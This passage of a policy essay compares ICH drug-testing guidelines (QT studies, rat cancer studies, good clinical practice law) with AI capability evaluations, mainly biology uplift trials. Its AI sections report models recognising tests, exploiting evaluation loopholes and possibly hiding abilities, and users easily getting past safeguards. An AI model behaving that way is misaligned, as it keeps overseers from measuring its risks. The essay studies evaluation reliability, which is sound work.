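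Two research consortia, IQ (an association of drug companies) and CSRC, tested the idea with the FDA. They picked six drugs for which earlier studies had already established the effect on the QT interval (Darpo, Benson and colleagues, 2015, *Results From the IQ‐CSRC Prospective Study*). Ondansetron, quinine, dolasetron, moxifloxacin and dofetilide lengthen it, and the allergy drug levocetirizine does not. Nine healthy volunteers took each drug at two dose levels, and six took placebo. For the five drugs that lengthen the interval, the researchers chose a first dose meant to lengthen it by 10 to 12 ms and a second meant to lengthen it by 15 to 20 ms.

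The researchers set the criteria for a correct result in advance. For five of the drugs, the line had to slope clearly upwards, and the upper limit at the lower dose had to exceed 10 ms. For levocetirizine, the upper limit had to stay below 10 ms at the higher dose, six times the therapeutic dose. All six drugs met their criteria.

The study tested only six drugs, and only one was negative, so it provided little evidence about false alarms. In simulations based on earlier trials, the method also missed weaker effects more often. With nine volunteers, it missed the effect of moxifloxacin 1 to 5 per cent of the time, but it missed 25 to 30 per cent of the time for a drug that lengthens the interval by under 8 ms.

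Regulators still moved quickly. By January 2015 the FDA had begun to waive thorough QT studies based on such data, according to the IQ Consortium's *IQ QTc Working Group Completion* (2015), and ICH changed its text that December. Since then, companies have been able to use the concentration analysis as the main basis for classifying a drug's risk. They may leave out the positive control if the volunteers reached concentrations far enough above those expected in patients, which in FDA practice means at least twice the highest expected concentration.

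Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, reviewed the 424 QT reports that the FDA assessed between 2016 and 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75 per cent of the reports in 2016 to 41 per cent in 2023, while the cheaper route rose from 6 to 39 per cent. The remaining thorough studies also shrank. Their median sample was 35 to 67 per cent smaller, depending on the design, where companies used the concentration analysis. Companies had first asked to take the cheaper route in 38 of the thorough studies they ran from 2016 on, and the FDA had refused 36 of those requests, mostly because the concentrations were too low. Since ICH's *Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2022), companies can use laboratory and animal results to make up for low concentrations.

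Johannesen and Garnett also co-wrote the six-drug study, so the review is not an independent assessment. It does report a concern among scientists that the focus on QT has led companies to drop promising drugs or overlook other kinds of toxicity.

### Predicting the rat study

Companies usually have to assess the cancer risk of any drug that patients will take for six months or more. Since the 1997 guideline S1B, they have normally done this with a two-year study in rats and another study in mice. Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented industry in the ICH working group, report in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) that the rat study uses 500 to 700 animals. Its results are often hard to use because rats develop some tumours through mechanisms that do not operate in people.

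Company toxicologists suspected that they could often predict the result of a rat cancer study. Scientists from 13 companies reviewed 182 compounds for three warning signs in the shorter studies done before the rat study: suspicious tissue changes, hormonal disturbance and damage to genes. When all three were absent, the rat study found no tumours in 82 per cent of cases, and the tumours in the other 18 per cent were of doubtful relevance to people. But signs chosen by searching finished studies may fit those studies only by chance. It was also unclear whether regulators would accept such evidence in place of a rat study.

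ICH therefore ran the exercise forwards. Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study*, describe the design, which ICH published in 2013:

1. A company with a rat study planned or under way wrote down what it expected the study to show and whether the result would add anything. It had to do so within the first 18 months of dosing, later 14, and without looking at interim results.
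2. Drug regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan, and later also Canada and Switzerland, each judged the same evidence separately. Their reviewers did not know the company or the compound.
3. When the rat study ended, the regulators decided whether it showed tumours, again without having the prediction in front of them.
4. They then put prediction and result side by side and asked whether the rat study had told them anything useful about the risk to people.

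Predictions fell into four categories, and only "uncertain" predictions called for a rat study. Companies submitted 49 assessments. One was excluded because it contained interim data, and three had no final rat report. The other 45 came from 22 companies.

| Regulators' forecast | Compounds | Tumours in rats | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
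| Uncertain, rat study useful | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Tumours likely in rats, unlikely in people | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in both | 12 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The companies placed 31 of the 45 compounds in the two lowest-risk categories, where the rat study would add nothing. At least one regulator agreed in 24 of these cases, or 77 per cent. In the other seven, every regulator wanted the rat study. The company and all the regulators agreed that the study was unnecessary for 12 compounds, and from this Bourcier and colleagues calculate that companies could have avoided about 27 per cent of the rat studies. That share may be too high for drugs in general, because companies chose which compounds to enter and ICH had asked particularly for those where a rat study seemed pointless.

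Forecasts of "no tumours" were much more accurate than forecasts of particular tumours, which often appeared in other organs or not at all. The one clear error among the compounds forecast to cause no tumours was a heart drug that caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. A six-month study had already shown heavier uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators had read this as a warning. In response, ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022) counts unexplained changes in the weight of reproductive organs as possible evidence of hormonal disturbance.

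ICH adopted this revision, S1B(R1), in August 2022, ten years after starting work on it. A company may now use six kinds of evidence to argue that a rat study would add nothing: how the drug's target works, what else the drug acts on, tissue changes in shorter studies, hormonal effects, damage to genes, and effects on the immune system. The company should consult the regulator before skipping the study, but need not do so if it runs the study. A mouse study remains part of the usual plan. Vahle and colleagues expect both companies and regulators to be cautious in the first years.

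### What the two studies had in common

The six-drug study showed that a small trial agrees with a thorough QT study, using drugs whose outcomes were known from earlier trials. The S1 study compared forecasts for 45 compounds with the tumours found in rats after two years of dosing, and with regulators' own opinion of what those tumours meant for people. Neither study checked its method against harm to patients. This validation is modest, and it depends on having an older test that everyone already accepts.

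Also to guard against hindsight bias, the heart researchers wrote their criteria before they saw the data, and the S1 companies wrote their forecasts before the data existed.

Finally, competitors pooled their results, because no single company had enough compounds to show regulators a pattern. Companies that joined the S1 study handed over assessments of drugs still in development and could not benefit directly, since they had to run the rat studies anyway. Because the assessments were confidential, only regulators discussed the individual cases, while industry's members of the working group saw anonymised results. Health Canada could join only in 2015, after it had signed a confidentiality agreement.

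### Do AI scores predict what people can do with a model?

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the thorough QT study, an older, more expensive, and widely trusted test. The closest substitute is an experiment with people that directly measures what the cheaper test is meant to indicate. Researchers have run a few such experiments on whether AI models help beginners with dangerous biology, a concern for governments.

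In AI evaluation, the inexpensive test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a leading model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. That score might lead readers to expect a beginner using the model to do well in a laboratory.

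*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The assessors did not know who was in which group. The main measure, which the researchers registered beforehand, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

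Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

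The data are consistent with an increase of up to about 2.6-fold, so they do not prove that the models gave no help. Under E14, researchers ask which effects the data exclude. If a doubling were the level of concern, the result would be positive by the logic of the heart test, because the trial did not exclude a doubling. E14 sets its threshold at 10 ms, but nobody has settled on a level of concern for this kind of trial, which the International Network's common guidance on AI evaluations does not cover.

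The same generation of models helped far more with computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. That comparison slightly favors the beginners, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and a group of only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks. Even so, the large effect on computer tasks, compared with an uncertain 1.4 for laboratory work, suggests that the benchmarks measure knowledge but leave out much of the manual skill.

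*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds similar gaps in 28 documented uses of AI in education, health care and software engineering, where systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. One recurring fault was treating a convenient measure as a stand-in for something more complicated without evidence that the two were correlated. The cases are not a random sample, so they don't establish how often this happens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach the same general conclusion about pre-release tests in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, sees an international consensus forming on this point.

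Some of the fault may lie in how testers report results. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares an average score to the share of jumps that a high jumper has cleared. Knowing that the athlete can clear two metres is a much better guide to the next jump than knowing that 85 per cent of past attempts succeeded. The paper proposes measuring a model's level of ability and comparing it with the level that a task demands. The concentration analysis for heart drugs works in a similar way and lets regulators estimate the effects of untested doses. ICH warns that such estimates are safer within the tested range than beyond it, and the same caution would apply to tasks harder than any in the test.

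These biology results are all for models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how much today's models would help a beginner.

### How a score can mislead

Unlike a pharmacologist, who controls the dose, an AI evaluator has to draw the ability out of the model, and the result depends on how well that is done. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners who were using them, so the beginners had left much of the available help unused. In the laboratory trial, participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with a cloning task, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. The scores of the unaided models may also be too low. Zhang and colleagues did not tune the prompts for the benchmark questions, and on one set of tasks they counted each refusal as a zero.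 This scoring treats a model that can answer but refuses the same as one that cannot answer, even though a determined user may get past the refusal. Almost nine in ten of their participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

ICH has companies test drugs well above the normal dose so that a hidden effect is more likely to appear. The equivalent for AI would be trying much harder to elicit an ability than any likely user would. The FDA set a factor of two for drugs, but no one has set a comparable figure for AI.

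Leaked questions inflate scores. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found the exact questions from two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted online. The researchers ended their work with the first early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the second. That request would not work for a model that may have been trained on the same web pages. ICH can publish every detail of E14, its drug-testing guideline, because a drug's effect on the QT interval does not depend on whether its maker knows the limit. An AI test loses value once its questions are public, so a common AI standard may have to describe how to build a test while the test itself stays secret.

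A model may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations than they used to, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Blinding in a drug study keeps people's expectations from affecting the results, as when a technician measures a longer interval because they know the volunteer took the drug. But a model, unlike a heart, might behave better because it is being observed, and careful laboratory practice by the testers does not prevent this.

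A positive control might help. Testers could train a model to hide a particular ability and see whether their evaluation finds it. If the evaluation missed the ability, a reassuring result on any other model would be weak evidence. If the evaluation found it, that would show only that it can detect the kind of concealment the testers built in. A model that had learned on its own to recognise tests might give different signs, and the International Network noted that there is no established way to detect recognition that a model does not mention in its answers.

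A benchmark also stops being useful once models beat nearly all experts on it, because it can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By December 2026, agents could often complete work that takes a skilled person a day or longer. A set of one-hour tasks would have been too hard to be of much use at the start of 2025 and too easy by the end of 2026. By comparison, the 10 ms limit has stood since 2005, and the S1 group could spend ten years on a rat study that had changed little since the 1960s.

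### Outside checks that already exist

Defenders of AI evaluation can fairly reply that the laboratory trial is itself a rigorous outside check. It had random assignment, blind assessment, a registered plan and 153 participants, compared with nine volunteers per drug in the six-drug study. Developers use such trials too. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials with beginners showed notable gains and contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier studies of this kind had very few participants, such as eight to ten. Several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help to beginners. E14 uses the same reasoning, treating a risk as present if the data do not exclude it.

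Some real events have also matched the test results. Hacking evaluations indicated that models could help with attacks, and AI companies report, in security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues, that criminals and state-linked groups now use AI in cyber operations. Agents also acted against real targets during AISI's hacking evaluation, which left little doubt that their hacking ability worked outside the simulation.

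A match between test scores and attacks found afterwards is still weaker evidence than a correct forecast. Nobody had written down how many attacks to expect at a given score, so the incidents could hardly have counted against the tests. The S1 companies filed assessments that later results could contradict. AI developers could do the same by filing a statement with a body such as AISI, before a release, of what their test results imply about misuse in the following months. The laboratory trial is no substitute for such a forecast, because its participants switched freely between three companies' models, so its outcome does not show whether any one company's tests had predicted it.

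The speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle to such work than it seems. The six drugs were useful because they were old and well understood. Researchers could likewise choose several retired models, measure how much each one helps people in trials, and then check whether evaluators who do not know the results can rank the models correctly using cheaper tests. Although the models would be obsolete by then, the test method could still work on newer ones, unless they recognise that they are being tested.

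## How legislation takes up a drug-testing guideline

The heart-rhythm and cancer guidelines each govern one kind of test, while E6, the ICH guideline on good clinical practice (GCP), governs the conduct of whole trials on people. EU legislation refers to ICH guidelines in only a few places, as Lindström notes, and E6 is one of the guidelines it names.

E6, which ICH adopted in 1996, sets out who must do what in a drug trial. An ethics committee reviews the trial's plan, called the protocol, before anyone takes part. The investigator, usually a doctor at a hospital, obtains each participant's informed consent, follows the protocol and keeps records. The sponsor, often the company that wants to sell the drug, chooses the investigators, reports serious side effects and sends monitors to compare the data it receives with the hospital's files. An inspector who arrives years later should be able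 to reconstruct from the records what happened to each participant.

ICH added to the text in 2016 and published a full rewrite, E6(R3), on 6 January 2025. The new version has a short set of principles and two annexes that explain how to apply them. Some lawmakers have since made the principles binding but not the annexes.

### Japan and China write their own versions

Japan was the first to write E6 into law, in an ordinance on GCP that its health ministry issued in March 1997. The ordinance turns E6's recommendations into legal articles on contracts, ethics review, consent, monitoring and records. It has the strongest of the four degrees of bindingness, because Japan's pharmaceutical law requires a company applying to sell a drug to support its application with trials run to the ministry's standards. A sponsor in Japan must therefore follow the ordinance but has no legal duty to follow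 E6 itself.

The ordinance replaced a 1989 administrative notice that had allowed participants to consent orally. From 1997 they had to consent in writing. Companies ran far fewer trials in Japan in the following years. The stricter rules probably contributed, but in 1998 ICH also made it easier to use foreign data in a Japanese application, which gave companies another reason to test elsewhere.

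China took the same route later. It already had binding GCP rules, which its drug regulator had revised in 2003, but many companies did not follow them. In July 2015, the regulator told the companies behind 1,622 pending applications to check their own trial data and warned them that inspectors would follow. With inspection now likely, the companies withdrew most of the applications.

China's drug regulator joined ICH in June 2017. In 2020 it and the National Health Commission issued new GCP rules, which took effect on 1 July and follow much of E6 as revised in 2016. China's Drug Administration Law, revised in 2019, requires everyone who develops medicines to comply with these rules. As in Japan, the national rules are binding, rather than E6 itself.

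The Chinese rules also require trials to respect the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, first adopted this statement of research ethics in 1964 and has revised it many times. Lawmakers elsewhere have found it harder to decide what to do with the Declaration than with E6.

### The European Union moves E6 from a recital to an article

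EU law took up E6 in stages. Directive 2001/20/EC required investigators and sponsors to follow GCP in all clinical trials of medicines, and defined GCP as "a set of internationally recognised ethical and scientific quality requirements". It did not name ICH, and it left the Commission to write the principles of GCP.

The European Commission's *Directive 2005/28/EC* (2005) mentioned ICH only in its preamble, where recital 8 stated that ICH's consensus paper, E6, "should be taken into account". A recital explains why lawmakers adopted a text and creates no duty by itself. The closest binding provision was Article 4, under which investigators and sponsors "shall consider all relevant guidance". *A New GCP Bible Is Born*, in Applied Clinical Trials, described the directive's approach as in line with ICH's paper. That was a fair reading, but no article required sponsors to consult E6 by name.

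Article 1 of the directive also let member states adapt some of the rules for non-commercial trials because, according to Recital 11, the conditions of such research make certain details of GCP "unnecessary or guaranteed by other means". By 2005, the Commission had thus accepted that the full GCP rules suited some trials better than others.

Member states put the directives into national law in different ways. According to the recitals of Regulation 536/2014 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014), harmonisation had only partly succeeded, and running one trial in several countries remained difficult. The Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, binds sponsors directly, without national legislation. Article 47 requires the sponsor and the investigator to follow the protocol and the principles of GCP, and in doing so to "take appropriate account of the quality standards and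 the ICH guidelines".

This is a reference clause, the third degree of bindingness. It creates a weaker duty than "shall comply". A sponsor may depart from E6 for good reasons but breaks the law by never considering it. The duty is also subordinate to other EU law, so the Regulation prevails where it conflicts with E6. Conflicts occur, and the European Commission (2023) included an entry on them in its questions and answers on the Regulation.

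A second rule extends GCP beyond Europe. Lindström points out that every trial in an EU marketing application must have followed GCP, wherever it took place. A hospital in India or Brazil that enrolls patients in such a trial must therefore follow it too, although EU inspectors have no general authority there.

Article 47 looks likely to survive the next reform. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten deadlines and lighten reporting in many parts of the Regulation, but a Council of the EU working text showing the proposed changes leaves Article 47 as it was. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, asked for amendments to the proposal that would name the World Medical Association's declarations on research ethics. The Regulation currently mentions the Declaration of Helsinki in its recitals but not in Article 47.

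### The United States drops the Declaration of Helsinki

American law does not name E6. The FDA published it in May 1997 as guidance, a type of document that carries the notice "You can use an alternative approach if it satisfies the requirements". Trials in the United States must follow separate, older federal regulations on consent, ethics boards and sponsors' duties. E6 has the second degree of bindingness for these trials, because no law requires it but sponsors need it in practice.

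A company can run a trial in another country without asking the FDA first, and later submit the results. Section 312.120 of the FDA's regulations sets the conditions for accepting them. Until 2008, the trial had to follow the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better. In April 2008, the FDA replaced this condition, effective that October. From then on, the trial had to be "conducted in accordance with good clinical practice", and the FDA had to be able to check the data by inspection if it thought this necessary.

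The new rule's definition of GCP repeats most of the definition in E6's glossary and adds requirements for ethics review and consent. American law therefore contains a small part of E6's text, without the guideline's name.

Critics, including Kimmelman, Weijer and Meslin (2009) in *Helsinki discords*, objected to the exchange because E6 left out duties set out in the Declaration. The World Medical Association's 2000 revision of the Declaration stated that doctors should test a new treatment against the best existing one, that participants should have access to the treatment if it proves successful, and that researchers should publish their results, including negative ones. E6, as it stood in 2008, imposed none of these duties. It is mainly about procedure: who reviews the trial, how participants consent, and how reliable the records are.

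Placebos had already caused a public dispute. In 2001, an American company planned to test a drug at hospitals in Latin America on premature babies with a dangerous lung condition. Some of the babies would have received a placebo, although doctors in the United States routinely used effective drugs for the condition. The consumer group Public Citizen protested, and the company changed the design. Critics feared that without the Declaration, the FDA would accept such trials from poor countries even though American ethics boards would not have approved them at home.

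Dagron identifies another gap, concerning research that offers no direct benefit to participants who cannot consent, such as small children or unconscious patients. The Declaration and the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine prohibit such research unless the risk and burden are minimal. The 1996 text of E6 allows it if the foreseeable risks are "low" and the negative effect on the person is "minimized and low". An official interpretation of the convention describes minimal risk as, at most, a very slight and temporary effect on health, and Dagron argues that "low" is hard to read as equally strict.

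The FDA answered mainly that it does not control the Declaration. The World Medical Association can amend it at any time, and a future version could contradict American law. The agency also considered GCP more detailed and more useful for judging whether a trial had protected its participants and produced reliable data. It thought GCP was flexible enough for countries that organise ethics review and consent differently.

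Fear that the text would change does not fully explain the FDA's decision to drop the reference, because the regulation cited the 1989 version and later amendments by the doctors' association had no effect on it. The FDA could have kept that version, as the Commission kept the 1996 version in its 2005 directive. But the 1989 text stated that every patient, including those in a control group, should receive the best proven treatment, and the FDA had long accepted placebo-controlled trials of new drugs for conditions that already had a treatment. Keeping the reference would have preserved a rule that the agency did not apply strictly. The critics were still right that the change removed the regulation's only mention of what researchers owe participants beyond safety, ethics review and consent.

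### The United Kingdom makes the principles law

The United Kingdom has gone further than the EU since leaving it. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require trials to be "conducted in accordance with the principles of good clinical practice" in ICH's guideline, "as amended from time to time". These replace principles that Britain had taken mostly from EU legislation. Both Houses of Parliament approved the regulations in draft, and they came into force on 28 April 2026, twelve months after ministers made them.

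MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, guidance from the British drug regulator, explains that the duty covers only the principles. The annexes fall under another rule, which requires investigators and sponsors to "have regard to all relevant guidance". So British law gives the parts of one guideline two different standings:

- *The principles* bind everyone who runs a trial. The regulator can issue an infringement notice for a breach, and a breach can be a criminal offence. Since the amendment, notices are available for the same provisions as prosecutions, according to *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions* (2026), which gives the regulator a milder tool.
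- *The annexes* require attention and, where a sponsor departs from them, a documented reason. The regulator does not ask for a line-by-line assessment. But it expects full compliance with the annexes if the trial supports an application to sell a medicine, or if the sponsor claims to follow E6.

The British duty to follow E6's principles applies beyond E6's stated scope. ICH wrote E6(R3) for trials whose results will go to regulators, and added that the principles may also suit other trials, depending on local requirements. The British rule covers all clinical trials of medicines, including a university study that compares two old drugs and will never form part of an application. The regulator argues that published results can change what doctors prescribe, so they need to be reliable whatever their purpose.

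Britain still requires trials to follow the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki, except where this would break its own regulations. *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment*, guidance updated in April 2026, lists the points of possible conflict. British rules are more flexible than the Declaration about placebos and do not oblige sponsors to provide treatment after the trial. Where the two conflict, sponsors should put British law first and record why. This exception addresses the FDA's concern about an outside text contradicting national law, so Britain did not have to delete its reference to the Declaration.

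Smaller differences between E6 and British law remain. E6 provides for reporting unexpected serious reactions to the ethics committee, in line with local rules. According to LexBlog, British law requires sponsors to report them to the regulator and not to the committee.

### What happens when ICH changes the text

A law can refer to an outside text in two ways. A fixed reference names one version, and later changes have no effect until the lawmaker amends the law. An open reference also covers later versions. The phrase "from time to time" in the British regulations makes their reference to E6 open.

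| | Standing of E6 | Effect of a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Written out in a ministerial ordinance | None until the ministry amends the ordinance or its official guidance |
| China | Written out, largely, in national GCP rules | None on those rules until the authorities revise them |
| EU | Named in a reference clause, with a duty to take account | Follows without new legislation, from a date that the European Medicines Agency announces |
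| United States | Guidance. A regulation on foreign trials defines GCP in its own words | The FDA publishes the new version as guidance, and the regulation stays the same |
| United Kingdom | Principles binding through a reference clause, annexes a matter for regard | New principles become binding without new legislation |

Under these arrangements, the EU could adopt E6(R3) without a vote in any parliament. The principles and Annex 1 took effect there on 23 July 2025, about six months after ICH adopted them. Annex 2 covers less conventional trials, such as those that participants join from home. ICH adopted it on 3 June 2026, the EU's scientific committee did so three weeks later, and it takes effect on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

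The United States was slower to commit to the guideline. The FDA had published a draft in May 2023, but in February 2025 it was still unclear to Kim and Livornese (*The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*, 2025) whether the agency would endorse the final text. Sidley's *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that it did so that September. The new version had taken effect in the EU on 23 July, so until the FDA adopted it, a company running trials in both places had a different current version to follow in each.

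Japan's method takes longer still. ICH completed the previous revision of the guideline in November 2016, and the ministry adopted it in Japan in July 2019. In the meantime, Japanese hospitals in international trials often had to follow a foreign sponsor's newer procedures as well as the domestic rules.

Open references save this time, but they raise a constitutional worry. If a law makes people follow a text that another body can change, that body can change the law. Members of parliament who approved the British regulations in 2025 also approved every later version of the principles, without being able to read them. ICH's regulators, none of whom British voters elect, will adopt the next version. The British clause also sets no transition period. Sponsors had a year to prepare for the 2025 version because the regulations themselves came into force with a delay, but nothing in the clause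 guarantees the same for the next one.

American administrative law largely rules out this technique for federal regulations. When an agency incorporates an outside publication by reference, the incorporation covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register has approved, not later revisions. The FDA's objection that others can change the Declaration is consistent with this rule. The rule also helps explain why the agency defined GCP in its own words in 2008 instead of citing E6.

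In the EU, the Court of Justice addressed a related problem in a 2022 case about cigarettes. An EU directive required manufacturers to measure tar and nicotine by methods in ISO standards, which ISO sells and the EU had not published in its Official Journal. The court upheld the directive but held that such standards bind the general public only if the EU publishes them there, though they can bind companies that have access to them. Article 47 already partly addressed this concern by requiring the Commission to make the ICH guidelines on GCP publicly available.

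The British case has good answers to this worry. The open reference carries full force only for the principles, which are general and change slowly. The British regulator has been a full member of ICH since May 2022 and helps decide on new versions. Parliament can also amend the regulations if it dislikes the result. However, these safeguards depend on someone noticing a change. The regulator is one of many members of the ICH Assembly, and a change in the principles would not come before Parliament unless a minister or another member raised it.

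Fixed references have a drawback too, because the law can keep requiring an outdated text. The British regulations, like the 2005 directive, required trials to follow the 1996 version of the Declaration of Helsinki. The World Medical Association revised the declaration in 2000, 2008, 2013 and 2024, but British law required the 1996 version until April 2026, by which time few researchers would have consulted it. A fixed reference to a guideline on a faster-moving subject, such as the AI testing that the EU Code of Practice covers, would become outdated much sooner.

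The EU's formula is probably the best compromise of the five. The law cites the guideline without a date, so the reference stays current, but requires people only to take "appropriate" account of it. The European Medicines Agency's committee considers each new version and announces when it will apply. If ICH adopted something unacceptable, the EU could decline to take it up, and a sponsor with good reasons could depart from it in the meantime. The drawback is uncertainty about how much account is appropriate, which inspectors settle case by case.

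### What compliance costs

The burden of E6 is hard to separate from that of the laws that incorporate it. In 2012, when proposing to replace the 2001 directive, the Commission reported that applications to run trials in the EU had fallen by 25 per cent between 2007 and 2011. Companies needed about twice as many staff to handle authorisations as before the directive, and the administrative costs of non-commercial sponsors had risen by 98 per cent. The average delay before a trial could start had grown by 90 per cent, to 152 days. Most of this burden came from separate applications in each country, which E6 does not require. Companies were also moving trials to cheaper countries in those years, which may explain part of the fall in applications. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the effects of E6 itself, though they are good evidence that the directive was burdensome.

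E6 does add the cost of monitoring. Under the 1996 text, sponsors are expected to send people to the hospitals to check the data, but can decide how much checking a trial needs. Many companies chose to compare every figure with the patient's file, because an inspector could hardly fault them for it. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,168 trials by 53 sponsors. Hospitals or sponsors corrected 3.7 per cent of the data after the first entry, but only 1.1 per cent of the data was corrected because of the comparison with patients' files. Nearly all the rest was either right from the start or contained errors that no one found.

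That 1.1 per cent could still matter if it included missed deaths or wrong doses, and the count does not separate grave mistakes from trivial ones. Monitors also find other problems, such as missing consent forms. A better test is to vary the amount of monitoring and compare the results. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test in a group of non-commercial German trials. Hospitals were randomly assigned to intensive visits or to a lighter programme matched to the trial's risk, and auditors then looked for serious violations. The lighter programme did no worse, within a margin set in advance. Much of the money that sponsors spent on intensive visits therefore probably brought little benefit.

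### The "bronze standard" and the third revision

Grimes, Hubacher and colleagues (2005) made the best-known case against E6 in *The Good Clinical Practice guideline*, calling it a "bronze standard". They first objected that ICH had produced the guideline by informal consensus among experts not named in the text, and had cited no research to support its requirements. Medical journals would not have accepted a treatment guideline written that way.

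They also argued that E6 emphasised the wrong things. It covers documents and monitoring at length, but says little about the features of a trial that prevent false results. One is concealed allocation, which keeps the doctor who enrols a patient from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, doctors can steer sicker patients away from the new drug, even unconsciously. In 1995 Schulz, one of the co-authors, had shown with other colleagues that trials with poor concealment overstated the benefit of treatment, exaggerating odds ratios by about 40 per cent on average. A trial could therefore comply fully with E6 and still mislead doctors. An excellent small trial might also fail an inspection because of its paperwork.

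Three of the critics had helped to write CONSORT, a checklist for reporting trials that cites research for its items, so they had a rival standard to recommend. ICH can also reply that it covers bias in a separate guideline, E9 on statistics, which treats randomisation and blinding in detail. That reply is sound for companies, whose statisticians follow both guidelines, but it helps less where the law names only E6. University researchers there have a legal reason to learn E6's rules on documents but no comparable reason to learn E9's rules on bias.

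Calls for reform continued in 2013, when Reith, Landray and colleagues argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials — Removing Unnecessary Obstacles* that rules meant to protect quality had made trials so complex and expensive that important questions went unanswered. In 2020, the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the African Academy of Sciences backed a new group, the Good Clinical Trials Collaborative, which published alternative guidance in 2022.

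Britain's RECOVERY trial of covid-19 treatments, which Landray helped to lead, complicates the argument. It collected little data on each patient, relied on routine hospital records for much of the follow-up, and enrolled more than 11,000 people in about three months of 2020. It found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The investigators ran it under GCP with the regulator's agreement. If E6 allowed a trial this simple, then much of the burden elsewhere came from how sponsors and inspectors read the guideline. Hardening may explain some of their caution, because a sponsor who could lose an application over a missing document has reason to keep every document, whether or not the guideline requires it.

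E6(R3) addresses the complaint about burden. Lindström describes the revision as part of a drive to modernise trials and cut unnecessary burden. Under its seventh principle, measures should be proportionate to the risks to participants and the importance of the data, and researchers should avoid unnecessary burden on participants and investigators. Other principles call for computer systems and data checks that are fit for purpose. The guideline also tells researchers to identify the factors critical to a trial's quality and concentrate on them, which is close to what the critics wanted. According to the European Medicines Agency, it promotes public registration of trials and reporting of results, which restores part of what critics missed after the FDA dropped the Declaration in 2008.

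Whether this reduces the work depends on the inspectors. The British regulator, the MHRA, expects a sponsor to base its reading of the guidance on a "robust justification in a risk assessment", so a sponsor that leaves out a pointless procedure must now write a document explaining why. This is a minor task for a large company, but a small university team may find it easier to keep the procedure. Respondents to the consultation asked regulators to judge proportionality consistently, because a sponsor running a trial in several countries has to satisfy the strictest inspector. The MHRA says it discusses differences with other inspectorates through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an international body.

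ICH has answered the complaint about evidence less well. It consulted more widely on E6(R3) than it had in the 1990s, but the new text still rests mainly on agreement among experts. Before ICH let companies skip the rat cancer study, it compared forecasts of the study's results with the actual results for 45 compounds. It has no comparable evidence that trials run according to E6 produce more reliable results or protect participants better than trials run in a simpler way, and such evidence would be difficult to collect now that the law requires GCP almost everywhere.

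A common standard can be worth having without such proof, because regulators accept one another's trial data more readily when everyone has worked to the same rules. This benefit goes to trials whose results are submitted to regulators in other countries. A hospital that compares two established drugs for its own patients is bound by the same law and pays to comply, but gets little of this benefit.

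## How a guideline binds companies and countries without legislation

Few ICH guidelines have been written into legislation as E6 has, yet companies plan years of testing around the others because reviewers expect the tests and because Congress has allowed one kind of guidance to be binding. Regulators abroad follow the guidelines because ICH makes implementation a condition of membership, or because their own manufacturers need to sell in ICH countries.

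### What reviewers expect

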